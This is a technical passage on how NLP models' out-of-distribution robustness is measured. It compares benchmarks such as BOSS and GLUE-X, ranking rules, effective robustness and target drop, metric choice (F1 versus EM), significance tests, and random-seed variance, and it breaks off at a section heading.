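BOSS is a set of out-of-distribution (OOD) tests for five tasks, from *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Each task has one dataset for fine-tuning and three for OOD testing. The researchers compared small fine-tuned models (T5, and DeBERTa for the name-finding task) with larger prompted ones. The table shows the average OOD scores of the small models and of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, prompted with a few examples from the fine-tuning dataset.

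| Task | Fine-tuning data | OOD tests | Metric | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST | Accuracy | 57.5 | 73.7 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | Accuracy | 59.6 | 68.3 |
| Inference | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | Accuracy | 45.5 | 53.2 |
| Finding names | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | F1 | 54.2 | 48.5 |
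| Question answering | SQuAD | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | F1 | 50.8 | 60.6 |

The small models beat the prompted text-davinci-003 on all five in-distribution tests. On the OOD tests, text-davinci-003 leads by 7.3 points on average but wins on only nine of the 15 datasets, so the average makes its lead look larger than the number of wins does.

The choice of datasets probably exaggerates that lead. When Yuan and colleagues had several candidates, they preferred the ones on which a fine-tuned model's score fell the most. For example, they left out the newspaper, Reddit and Amazon questions in the 2020 replication of SQuAD because a fine-tuned T5 still scored 89.0 F1 on them. Datasets chosen because one type of model does badly on them will tend to favor other types. Some of the datasets may also have been in the prompted models' pretraining data.

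Label balance seems to have distorted some of the toxicity scores. With examples in its prompt, LLaMA-7B has the highest accuracy of any model on Civil Comments, 89.7%, and the lowest on AdvCivil, 20.2%. T0-3B, prompted without examples, has the lowest on Civil Comments, 10.6%, and the highest on AdvCivil, 80.9%. The most likely explanation is that LLaMA-7B called nearly every comment harmless, T0-3B called nearly every comment toxic, and the two test sets have opposite label balances. The paper describes a step that balances the classes, but these scores would be very strange on balanced data. A confusion table for each model would show whether this explanation is right. Macro-F1 would too, because a model that always gives the same one of two labels scores below 50 on any test that contains both.

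The pattern is similar on ContractNLI, where T0-3B and T5-3B, prompted without examples, both score exactly 46.29%, which suggests that they predicted the same label for every input. Both still beat the fine-tuned model, which scores 37.06%.

These prompted models are now several generations old, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current models. Fine-tuning may still give a model an advantage on in-distribution tests by teaching it the annotators' habits, as it may have done on BIRD.

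### Turning several tasks into one ranking

A benchmark with several tasks needs a rule for combining them. In this example, the two most common rules choose different winners:

| Model | Sentiment | Inference | Grammar | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 76 | 20 | 62.3 | 1.33 |
| B | 90 | 75 | 35 | 66.7 | 1.67 |
| C | 85 | 70 | 10 | 55.0 | 3.00 |

Model A wins two tasks by one point each, and Model B wins the third by 15 points, so B has the higher mean score even though A has the better mean rank.

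The mean score makes sense when a point is worth about the same on every task. If all three columns were accuracies and users sent equal numbers of each kind of request, the mean would be the share of requests the model handles correctly. That reasoning fails when the columns have different units. The task with the widest spread of scores can also determine which model has the highest mean.

Mean rank avoids the problem of units, but it counts a tiny lead the same as a huge one. It also depends on the other models in the table. If C scored 25 on grammar instead of 10, it would come between A and B on that task, and A and B would tie at a mean rank of 1.67 even though their scores had not changed.

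GLUE-X has both problems in real data. For sentiment, models train on SST-2 film reviews and are tested OOD on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. RTE, MRPC and QQP, together with HANS, serve as OOD tests for one another, and the OOD test for CoLA, a grammar task, comes from school English exams. The metric is accuracy on four of the eight tasks, the mean of accuracy and F1 on MRPC and QQP, and a correlation on CoLA and the text-similarity task STS-B.

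Even so, ranking models by mean score and by mean rank gives nearly the same order. Kendall's tau between the two is 0.88, based on the scores Yang and colleagues published for their 19 models. Ten of the 171 pairs of models change order, and one pair ties on mean rank. ELECTRA-large comes first and T5-large second either way, while RoBERTa-large and BART-large swap third and fourth. Most of the other changes are among six models whose mean scores are within 0.6 points of each other.

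ELECTRA-large's first place is safer than the size of its lead. Its mean is 2.1 points above T5-large's, and 1.4 of those points come from CoLA, where the models' scores range from 10 to 38. It still leads without CoLA, by 0.7 points. (The paper's text credits RoBERTa-large with the best results on SST-2 and CoLA, but its table gives both to ELECTRA-large.)

MRPC shows the opposite problem. All 19 models score between 49 and 55 on its OOD tests, and T5-small, one of the smallest, comes first by 0.04 points. Mean rank gives that ordering as much weight as the one on CoLA. Humans scored 84.7 on the same tests. Their mean score across all tasks is 81.3, against 69.7 for ELECTRA-large, but ranking them alongside the models gives similar mean ranks of 2.1 and 3.0.

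### Win rates and pairwise models

Win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Averaged over all opponents and tasks, it contains the same information as mean rank. With n models,

win rate = (n − mean rank) / (n − 1)

Win rate against a single baseline is different, and it can contradict both rules. Yuan and colleagues tested several training methods that were meant to improve robustness, and three of them have scores for every BOSS task. These are the means over the 15 OOD datasets, calculated from the published scores:

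| Method | Mean score | Mean rank | Record against ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 55.2 | 1.90 | 9 wins, 6 losses |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.3 | 2.63 | |
| Label smoothing | 54.0 | 2.70 | 7 wins, 8 losses |
| Focal loss | 53.8 | 2.77 | 8 wins, 1 tie, 6 losses |

FreeLB, which trains the model on slightly altered word vectors, comes first by every ranking rule. Focal loss, which gives difficult examples more weight in training, comes last by mean score and mean rank but beats ordinary fine-tuning more often than it loses. Its mean is below that of ordinary fine-tuning because of a single 8.1-point loss on CoNLL. The win rate is a reasonable choice for judging whether a new method would help on a typical dataset, but the mean or the individual scores are better for judging the risk of a large failure.

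Pairwise models estimate each system's strength from the results of many comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, system i has a strength pᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A Bradley–Terry ranking is useful when the comparisons are incomplete, or when a judge can say which of two responses is better but can't score either one meaningfully. For classification, it may add nothing. Suppose a model wins an item when it is right and its opponent is wrong, and the two tie when both are right or both are wrong. The model's wins minus its losses against that opponent then equal the number of items times its lead in accuracy. If every pair of models is compared on every item, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the accuracy ranking.

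The result changes if confidence determines the winner of each comparison. Levtsov and Ustalov first counted the model whose output was closer to the right answer as the winner of each toxicity comparison. The resulting Bradley–Terry ranking had a correlation of −0.23 with the accuracy ranking. Some models, such as XGBoost, output only 0 or 1, so when they were right they beat a model that was also right but output 0.9. Rounding all outputs to 0 or 1 raised the correlation to 0.93. The remaining difference probably comes from sampling, since the researchers used a random selection of comparisons instead of all of them.

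## Does "more robust" mean a higher score, a smaller drop or a place above the trend?

Researchers use "more robust" in all three senses, and the three can rank models in opposite orders. On the Amazon questions from the 2020 replication of SQuAD, UnsupervisedQA has the lowest F1 of 112 models, but it also has the fourth-smallest drop from SQuAD and beats the score the general trend predicts by more than any other model. In GLUE-X, T5-small's rank also depended on whether the metric was the performance drop or the OOD score.

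### The measures

The OOD score ignores how a model did on the original test. Two other measures compare the two scores:

performance drop = ID score − OOD score

share retained = OOD score / ID score

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the model with the higher score on new data also has the larger drop. One model falls from 80% to 75% on new data, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores one point higher on the new data but loses 14 points, while the first loses five. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust, although someone who only has to label the new images would pick the second.

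Their own measure takes account of the fact that models with high ID scores usually have high OOD scores too. They plot both scores for many ordinary models, fit a trend β through the points, and ask how far a given model lies above it:

effective robustness = OOD score − β(ID score)

A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, however good or bad it is. Since a training method could raise effective robustness while making the model worse on both tests, Taori and colleagues add a second check:

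relative robustness = OOD score with the method − OOD score without it

Image classifiers trained to resist deliberate attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of small changes between video frames. But on the same test, the relative robustness of such training averaged −8.5 points for one common type of network, so on average the training lowered the score that users would care about.

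All of these measures leave open whether the new data are simply harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, therefore also train the model on the new kind of data and use that result as the baseline:

target drop = score when trained and tested on the new data − OOD score

Suppose a model scores 90 on the data it trained on and 75 on new data. If training on the new data instead would have raised that second score to 80, the target drop is 5, and most of the 15-point performance drop comes from the new data being harder. If it would have lowered the score to 70, the target drop is −5, and training on the original data worked better than training on the new data.

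### Why the axes are stretched

Effective robustness depends on the shape of the trend, and a straight line through raw percentages often fits badly. On the Amazon questions, Miller and colleagues fitted a line with a slope of 1.36 to the raw F1 scores. That line would predict an F1 of zero for a model that scores about 35 on SQuAD, and a negative F1 for any model that scores lower.

Two transformations avoid impossible predictions by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%:

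logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p)

The logit of an accuracy is the natural logarithm of its odds. The probit is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On either scale, going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 60%, which makes sense if one looks at errors, because the first change halves them.

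Equal shifts on these scales correspond to very different changes in percentage points. Dividing the odds of a right answer by three lowers one model's accuracy from 95% to 86%, another's from 75% to 50% and a third's from 20% to 8%. All three models lie on one straight line on a logit plot, but on a curve on ordinary axes.

There is a simple model in which the probit line is exact. Suppose that question difficulty follows a normal curve on each test, with mean μ₁ and spread σ₁ on the ID test and μ₂ and σ₂ on the OOD test. If a model with skill θ answers every question easier than θ, then

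probit(ID score) = (θ − μ₁) / σ₁

probit(OOD score) = (θ − μ₂) / σ₂

and eliminating θ gives

probit(OOD score) = (σ₁/σ₂) × probit(ID score) + (μ₁ − μ₂)/σ₂

The slope depends on the spreads and the intercept on the difference in average difficulty. The important assumption is that the same questions are hard for all models, so a model with different strengths may not lie on the line.

A good fit doesn't prove that this explanation is true. On a remade test set for image classifiers, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found an R² of 0.98 on ordinary axes and 1.0 on logit or probit axes. But *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) fitted two straight lines joined at a bend on ordinary axes and got almost exactly the same R² as the probit line. The probit scale is a convenient way to describe a gentle curve, and other curves may fit equally well.

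In question answering, EM is the share of questions answered correctly, so its logit is a log-odds. Mean F1 also includes partial credit, so its logit can still be computed but can't be interpreted as a log-odds.

### One pair of models under every measure

SpanBERT, one of the best systems on SQuAD, and UnsupervisedQA, the worst, lose almost the same number of F1 points on the Amazon questions. The table compares them using scores from Miller and colleagues. The last row is calculated from their published slopes and the models' average scores, excluding the five systems from the MRQA competition.

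| Measure | SpanBERT, F1 | UnsupervisedQA, F1 | SpanBERT, EM | UnsupervisedQA, EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD score | 94.6 | 54.7 | 88.8 | 44.2 |
| Amazon score | 84.8 | 45.0 | 70.6 | 32.1 |
| Drop in points | 9.8 | 9.7 | 18.2 | 12.1 |
| Share retained | 90% | 82% | 80% | 73% |
| Drop in logits | 1.14 | 0.39 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| Points above the straight trend | 3.9 | 18.3 | 4.4 | 18.6 |

SpanBERT has the higher score and retains a larger share of it, while UnsupervisedQA has the smaller drop in logits and the higher effective robustness. The two tie on the drop in F1 points.

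The share retained and the logit drop disagree because the first measures how much of the original score remains, while the second measures the change in log-odds. SpanBERT's F1 shortfall from 100 nearly triples, from 5.4 points to 15.2, while UnsupervisedQA's grows by about a fifth, from 45.3 to 55.0. A loss of the same number of points removes a larger share of a weak model's score but multiplies a strong model's shortfall by more.

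Switching from F1 to EM changes which model is favored on only one measure, the drop in points. The two models tie under F1, but UnsupervisedQA has a six-point advantage under EM, presumably because more of SpanBERT's Amazon answers overlap with the reference without matching it exactly.

UnsupervisedQA's 18.3 points of effective robustness are uncertain because only one other model scores below 70 on SQuAD, which leaves little data to fit the trend at that end. The figure also depends on the shape of the trend line. With a straight line on probit axes, UnsupervisedQA's effective robustness falls to about 11.5 points and SpanBERT's falls from 3.9 to about 1, though UnsupervisedQA still ranks first of the 112 models.

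### Do better models lose less?

The slope of the trend answers this question, and the answer depends on the axes. If the slope is b, each extra point on the ID test changes the expected drop by 1 − b points. With a slope above 1, stronger models lose less. These are the slopes that Miller and colleagues report:

| Test set | F1, raw | F1, probit | EM, raw | EM, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
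| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.94 |

Stronger models lose fewer F1 points on Reddit and Amazon. A model that scores ten points higher on SQuAD would typically lose 3.6 fewer points on Amazon. When the same scores are converted to probit units, though, stronger models lose more on every test set. A paper reporting that "better models are more robust" therefore needs to specify the scale.

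On the newspaper questions, the raw slope is above 1 for F1 and below 1 for EM. Most of this difference again comes from one submission, XLNet. By a rough calculation, leaving it out would raise the EM slope to about 1.

### Harder data or a weaker model?

Calderon and colleagues needed labelled training data from every domain to compute target drops, so they built a benchmark in which each domain could be used for training or testing. It has seven tasks, each with five or six domains, such as reviews of different products or Wikipedia articles on different subjects. They used F1 rather than EM to score the classification and question-answering tasks, and BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word vectors, to score the writing tasks.

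The two drops are connected by a simple identity:

performance drop = target drop + (ID score − score when trained and tested on the new data)

For each model, the performance drop and the target drop differ by the difference in difficulty between the two domains. This difference cancels out when averaged over all pairs of domains in both directions, so the mean performance drop and the mean target drop are equal. For a single pair, it can make up most of the performance drop. Among fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty accounted for between 75% and 96% of the variation in the performance drop on five of the seven tasks. Part of this relationship is expected because both quantities are calculated from the ID score, but the corresponding figures for the target drop were only 2% to 60%.

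The difference between a hard dataset and a failure to generalise matters most in tests chosen for their difficulty. The selection process for BOSS, for example, favoured datasets on which a fine-tuned model's score fell a lot, so a large performance drop there may reflect a hard dataset, a failure to generalise or both. A performance drop can also understate a failure to generalise, because a model's score can hold steady on easier data while being far below what it could have been. In sentiment analysis, RoBERTa-large's worst performance drop was 13.9 points, while its worst target drop was 19.8.

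The target drop can also mislead when used to rank models, because a model that learns badly from the new data has a low baseline and therefore a small drop. Measuring it requires a second training run and enough labelled examples to train on. Miller and colleagues collected only test sets, so target drops can't be calculated for their models. Human scores can serve as a rough guide to difficulty instead, but they depend on the metric too, since people also lost far more on Amazon by EM than by F1.

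Calderon and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with prompted ones. The table shows GPT-4, with four examples in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model that did best on development data from the training domain. For GPT-4, "same domain" means the four examples came from the same domain as the test question.

| Task | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, new domain | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, new domain |
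|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.2 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 91.7 |
| Inference | 87.0 | 86.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| Sentiment about a specific feature | 51.0 | 47.9 | 74.4 | 47.2 |
| Question answering | 71.0 | 71.1 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| Writing questions | 76.0 | 75.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Summarising | 64.1 | 64.0 | 63.2 | 62.0 |
| Writing titles | 58.0 | 57.9 | 65.1 | 63.2 |

GPT-4 is more robust by performance drop on six of the seven tasks and ties on the seventh, but it scores higher than the fine-tuned model in the new domain on only three. In the third row, the most extreme case, the fine-tuned model loses 27.2 points and GPT-4 loses 3.1, yet their scores in the new domain are within a point of each other.

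The comparison of drops isn't quite fair, either. When the test domain changes, the fine-tuned model has been trained on thousands of examples from the wrong domain, while GPT-4 is given only four in its prompt. A small drop for GPT-4 is useful evidence that the choice of examples hardly matters, but this is a much weaker test of robustness. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

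### The trend across 350 question-answering models

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) ran the largest study of effective robustness in question answering, *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested more than 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. SQuAD was the ID test. The 15 OOD tests were the four sets from the SQuAD replication and eleven from MRQA, including exam questions, quiz questions and medical articles. They fitted the baseline trend to fully fine-tuned models and scored all models by F1.

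Most fine-tuned models lay close to one trend. Models of different designs lay close to the same trend when they all used span prediction, in which an added layer picks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. Updating only a small share of the parameters made no noticeable difference. Two training methods meant to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, also made no noticeable difference. FreeLB had the best mean OOD score among the methods tested on BOSS, but a method can raise OOD scores without raising effective robustness if it raises ID scores too.

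Only models with little or no fine-tuning lay above the trend. Zero-shot models, which got only the passage and question, lay well above it, as did models that saw one or four sample questions in their prompt. Models fine-tuned on a few examples also lay above it if they were trained to write out the answer, but not if they were trained to predict a span. Awadalla and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues, working at the same time, also found no extra robustness in models fine-tuned on few examples.

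For several GPT-style models, increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 reduced effective robustness. Effective robustness can fall while the OOD score rises, as long as the ID score rises faster, so this reduction doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning damaged OOD performance.

The best fine-tuned model and the best model with examples in its prompt had similar average F1 on the OOD tests, but the fine-tuned model was more than ten points ahead on SQuAD, the in-distribution test. The prompted model therefore has a smaller drop and higher effective robustness, yet a user would have no reason to prefer it based on these scores.

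"In-distribution" is also a doubtful label for a zero-shot model. The model never trained on SQuAD's training set, so SQuAD is another unfamiliar test, unless the questions were in its pretraining data. A small difference between its scores on SQuAD and another dataset may only mean that the two are about equally hard for it. The same objection applies to UnsupervisedQA if, as the name suggests, it was trained without SQuAD's labelled answers.

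Whether larger models are more robust depends on the measure. Awadalla and colleagues found no strong relation between size and effective robustness for BERT and GPT-2. Calderon and colleagues found that larger fine-tuned models had higher scores in new domains and smaller drops, especially on classification tasks. These results can both hold, because if larger models move up along the trend, their OOD scores rise while their effective robustness stays at zero. If the trend has a slope above 1, their drops also shrink. The OOD score is the more useful measure for a team choosing between a small and a large model, while effective robustness is more useful to a researcher asking whether size does anything beyond raising ID scores.

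### What nobody has checked under exact match

Awadalla and colleagues give only F1 in the paper and its appendix. Their results therefore leave open whether the following would hold under EM:

- zero-shot and prompted models lie above the trend;
- the best prompted model matches the best fine-tuned one on OOD data;
- design, size and parameter-efficient training make little difference;
- more fine-tuning examples reduce effective robustness.

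The second finding looks the most likely to change with the metric. Prompted models have at most four examples to learn how long SQuAD's answers usually are, so a tie under F1 could easily become a clear loss under EM. InstructGPT lost points under EM for the same reason.

The first finding might survive, but for a bad reason. Suppose a model words its answers in a way that costs it k points of EM on both tests. Its OOD score falls by k, and the score that the trend predicts for it falls by b × k, where b is the slope. Its effective robustness therefore changes by

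(b − 1) × k

On the Amazon questions, the EM slope is 1.18. If a model on the trend lost 20 points on each test through awkward wording, its effective robustness would rise by 3.6 points. Its drop between the two tests would stay the same, and its OOD score would be 20 points lower. If the slope were below 1, the same wording would reduce the model's effective robustness.

The third finding is probably the safest, at least for models that predict spans and were trained on the same answers. EM and F1 ranked such models almost identically on the newspaper, Reddit and Amazon questions. Effective robustness is still a harder test of agreement than rank, because it removes the large differences between models and leaves the small ones, on which EM and F1 agree less.

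### Robustness that comes and goes during fine-tuning

A model's place relative to the trend, its effective robustness, can change during a single training run. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured it after every pass through the training data. They used image classifiers, so the results are only suggestive for language models. In pretrained models, effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end, it had vanished on ImageNetV2, a remade version of the original test, but some remained on two other test sets. Models that started from random weights never had much.

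Accuracy kept rising on both the ID and the OOD test while effective robustness declined. Picking the checkpoint with the highest effective robustness would therefore give a model that is less accurate on new data than the final one. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness high at high accuracy, but none worked.

The peak may still be more than an artefact of the measure. Models near it correctly classified about 10% of the examples that no other model in the comparison got right, and their predictions were unusually different from those of other models. This fits the simple model of the probit line, which holds only if the same examples are hard for all models. Larger and more varied pretraining data raised the peak. One plausible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model things that ordinary models of the same accuracy haven't learned, and that fine-tuning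 gradually makes it more like them.

Language models don't always follow this pattern. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, performance on other tasks improved only late in fine-tuning, so stopping early would have missed the improvement in OOD score.

### Where the trend breaks down

Effective robustness means little without a stable trend to measure it from. Awadalla and colleagues found much the same pattern on most of their 15 test sets as in the average, but SearchQA, whose passages come from web searches, was one exception. Better SQuAD scores brought smaller gains there than on other test sets, and only the largest zero-shot and prompted models, such as GPT-J and OPT-175B, still had an advantage over fine-tuned ones.

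The test procedure may have contributed to this. For models with examples in the prompt, the researchers cut each test passage to 200 tokens. This could remove the answer from a long set of search results more often than from a SQuAD paragraph, which would lower the OOD score more than the ID score. The cut can't explain the zero-shot results unless the researchers also shortened those passages.

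On DROP, which requires arithmetic, scores rose slowly until models reached about 70 F1 on SQuAD and quickly after that. A straight line fitted to these points would make models near 70 F1 on SQuAD look fragile and those with the lowest and highest SQuAD scores look robust.

The way a test set is built can also bend the trend. ImageNet-A, an image test, contains only pictures that one model, ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 did hardly better than chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models. Adversarial questions weaken the relation. On the version of SQuAD with a misleading sentence added to each passage, a straight line accounts for only 73% of the variation in F1, less than on the newspaper, Reddit or Amazon questions.

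Shortcuts are a more general cause. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation between ID and OOD accuracy stayed curved, even on probit axes, when the data contained a spurious correlation, where a feature goes with the right answer without being the reason for it. Without one, the relation was straight on those axes. Results on HANS show how this can happen in language. ESIM beat DA on MNLI but did no better on HANS, where the word-overlap shortcut doesn't help.

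Training settings can also disrupt the trend. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) varied the optimizer (the algorithm that updates a model's weights) and its settings. The resulting scores did not necessarily lie on a line, even on a probit scale.

Recent results on language models are mixed. In the 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, all but six of the 22 probit lines fit closely. In Boglioni and colleagues' study, the OPT model that came first on MNLI did no better than chance on PAWS, so a good score on one OOD test doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

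## Is the metric's effect larger than chance and the choice of test set?

The size of the metric's effect depends on how differently the models answer. For fine-tuned question-answering models with similar answer styles, switching from F1 to exact match (EM) changes the ranking about as much as asking new questions about the same kind of text, and less than moving to another text source. When the comparison includes prompted models, the switch can reorder models far more than chance would. On tests that target a shortcut, retraining the same model can matter more than changing the metric or the test set.

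### How much of a score is luck

A test set is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and a model's score would be slightly different on another sample. For EM, where a share p of n answers match, the usual size of that difference is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side. For a model with an EM of 80%, that is ±0.8 points on the 10,065 newspaper questions, ±4.5 on the 301 NQ-Open questions that people marked, and ±8 on the 100 corrected BIRD questions. F1 intervals are usually narrower, because partial credit puts many answers between 0 and 1. On the newspaper questions they are about ±0.5 for the stronger models.

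The formula assumes the questions are independent. The newspaper questions come from 797 articles, or about 13 per article, and a model that misreads an article may get several of them wrong. The new Wikipedia set has 7,938 questions from only 48 articles. If k is the number of questions per article and r is the correlation between a model's results on two questions from the same article, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)r). With an r of 0.05, the factor would be 1.3 for the newspaper set and 3 for Wikipedia. The intervals that Miller and colleagues published don't include this correction.

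Many current models also choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

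Two models' scores can differ by more than chance even if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If each score has standard error s, the intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9s apart. But the standard error of the difference is 1.4s, so a gap of 2.8s is already significant at the 5% level.

That calculation treats the models as if they had answered different questions. When they answer the same ones, a paired test is more sensitive. McNemar's test, the standard choice for EM, ignores the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. If b is the number that only model A answered exactly and c the number that only model B did, then

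z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin flip, and z would fall outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

F1 gives partial credit for an answer, so researchers often compare models with a paired bootstrap. They subtract model B's F1 from model A's on every question, then draw as many questions as the test set contains, at random with replacement, and average the differences. They repeat the draw and the averaging 10,000 times to see how much the gap depends on the sample. If model A leads in at least 97.5% of the draws, its lead is significant at about the 5% level. The test is paired because each draw uses the same questions for both models.

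### A swap on the newspaper questions

Here are two systems that change places on the newspaper questions, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| System | F1 | Rank by F1 | EM | Rank by EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+WWM+MT | 89.4 (88.9–89.9) | 11 | 79.4 (78.6–80.2) | 21 |
| InfoWord base | 88.6 (88.0–89.1) | 16 | 80.6 (79.8–81.4) | 12 |

The intervals overlap on both metrics, but an unpaired test gives a z of about 2.1 for each gap, so each is barely significant on its own. The two gaps are in opposite directions.

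A paired test would probably give a larger z for EM. InfoWord matches the reference on about 121 more questions than the other system, but the published scores don't show how many questions only one of the two answered exactly. The table shows what McNemar's test would give for several possible counts.

| Questions that only one system answered exactly | z |
|---|---|
| 32% (as if their errors were unrelated) | 2.1 |
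| 20% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 3.8 |
| 5% | 5.4 |

The true share is probably well below 32%, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions.

However, this pair stands out from 5,356 possible pairs of models. If all the models were equally good, about 270 of those pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of comparisons, would require a z of about 4.4. Neither lead is likely to pass that test unless the two models fail on nearly the same questions.

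Subtracting EM from F1 gives the partial credit each system earned for inexact answers, which is 10.0 points for BERT+WWM+MT and 8.0 for InfoWord. By a rough calculation, the standard error of that 2.0-point difference is at most 0.4, so z is nearly 5, or nearly 4 after allowing for several questions per article. So F1 almost certainly favors BERT+WWM+MT relative to EM, but it's less certain that BERT+WWM+MT is really ahead on F1 and InfoWord on EM.

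BERT+MT, a related submission, shows a similar pattern. It is within 0.1 points of the plain BERT-Large baseline on SQuAD by both metrics, but trails it by 2.3 points of F1 and 4.4 of EM on the newspaper questions. The two "+MT" systems may therefore share some behavior that appears on newspaper text, though the scores are not enough to identify it.

With each system's F1 and EM on every question, and the article each question came from, one could tell whether the change in ranking is larger than chance. One could draw whole articles at random with replacement and count how often BERT+WWM+MT leads on F1 but trails on EM in the same draw. To avoid relying on an unusual pair, one could look for pairs of systems that swap ranks in half of the articles and test them on the other half.

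### The same model trained twice

These tests compare two finished models, but a paper usually makes a claim about a training method. The same method can produce quite different models when the random seed changes. The seed is a number that sets the computer's random choices, which typically include the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. The table shows the runs' accuracy on MNLI and on parts of HANS, which tests for the word-overlap shortcut.

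| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | below 0.5 |
| HANS, word overlap, entailed | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| HANS, word overlap, not entailed | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – extra phrase after the subject | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

On MNLI, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, and 66% of the examples were labeled correctly by all 100 runs. A researcher could not have known from the MNLI scores that some runs had largely avoided using the shortcut while others hadn't.

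The standard deviation in the third row of the table is 12 points, so two single runs of the same method will often differ by 17 points or more. With five runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods would still be about 8 points. In a paper that reports one run of each method, a gain that came from the seed could easily look like an effect of the method.

The metric affects how visible this variation is. The third row covers one of six equal parts of HANS, so a rise from 5% to 55% there adds only about 8 points to overall accuracy. Worst-group accuracy by sentence type would not show this rise at all, just as it did not show the differences between DA, ESIM, SPINN and BERT.

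All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would make the results more variable, and *The MultiBERTs* (2021) supports this. Two fine-tuned models from the same pretraining run agreed on 88% of the HANS pairs without entailment, compared with 82% for models from different runs. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pretraining seed explained 90% of the variation in how well fine-tuned models generalised. The researchers picked the seven pretraining seeds to cover the full range of results, which would inflate this figure, but the pretraining seed also mattered more than the fine-tuning seed in a random sample of 43.

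### Seeds in larger and newer models

In-distribution scores can also vary a lot with the random seed, especially on small datasets. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on 13 tasks. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 points on QQP and 0.24 on BoolQ, but 12.8 on COPA, a small test of cause and effect, and 18.2 on the SuperGLUE version of RTE.

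The RTE figure probably reflects failed runs. Mean accuracy on RTE was 69.6, and three runs near 85 with two near 47 would give almost exactly that mean and standard deviation. If so, the mean describes none of the five runs well, and the median would be more informative.

Individual answers can also change while accuracy stays stable. On BoolQ, pairs of RoBERTa runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average, even though their overall scores were nearly identical. This helps in reading the McNemar table, because two different systems should disagree at least as often as two runs of one system.

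A speech model also had stable in-distribution scores and unstable OOD scores. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) used six random seeds to train a language model to transcribe speech, and measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the reference transcript. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-back recordings from LibriSpeech, the training source, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, another collection of recordings. A seed's in-distribution result didn't predict its OOD result.

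*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a LoRA fine-tuning run, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, and changed only the random seed. The benchmark was fixed and the model always chose its most probable next token, so any change in the score came from training. Scores varied between seeds by roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually report. The researchers concluded that some of the differences between training methods they had previously reported from single runs were too small for their test to detect.

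None of these studies reports whether the same seeds score highest on EM and F1. Miller and colleagues ran one submission of each system, so it's also unknown whether a retrained XLNet would lose as much EM on newspaper text.

### Do out-of-distribution tests agree with each other?

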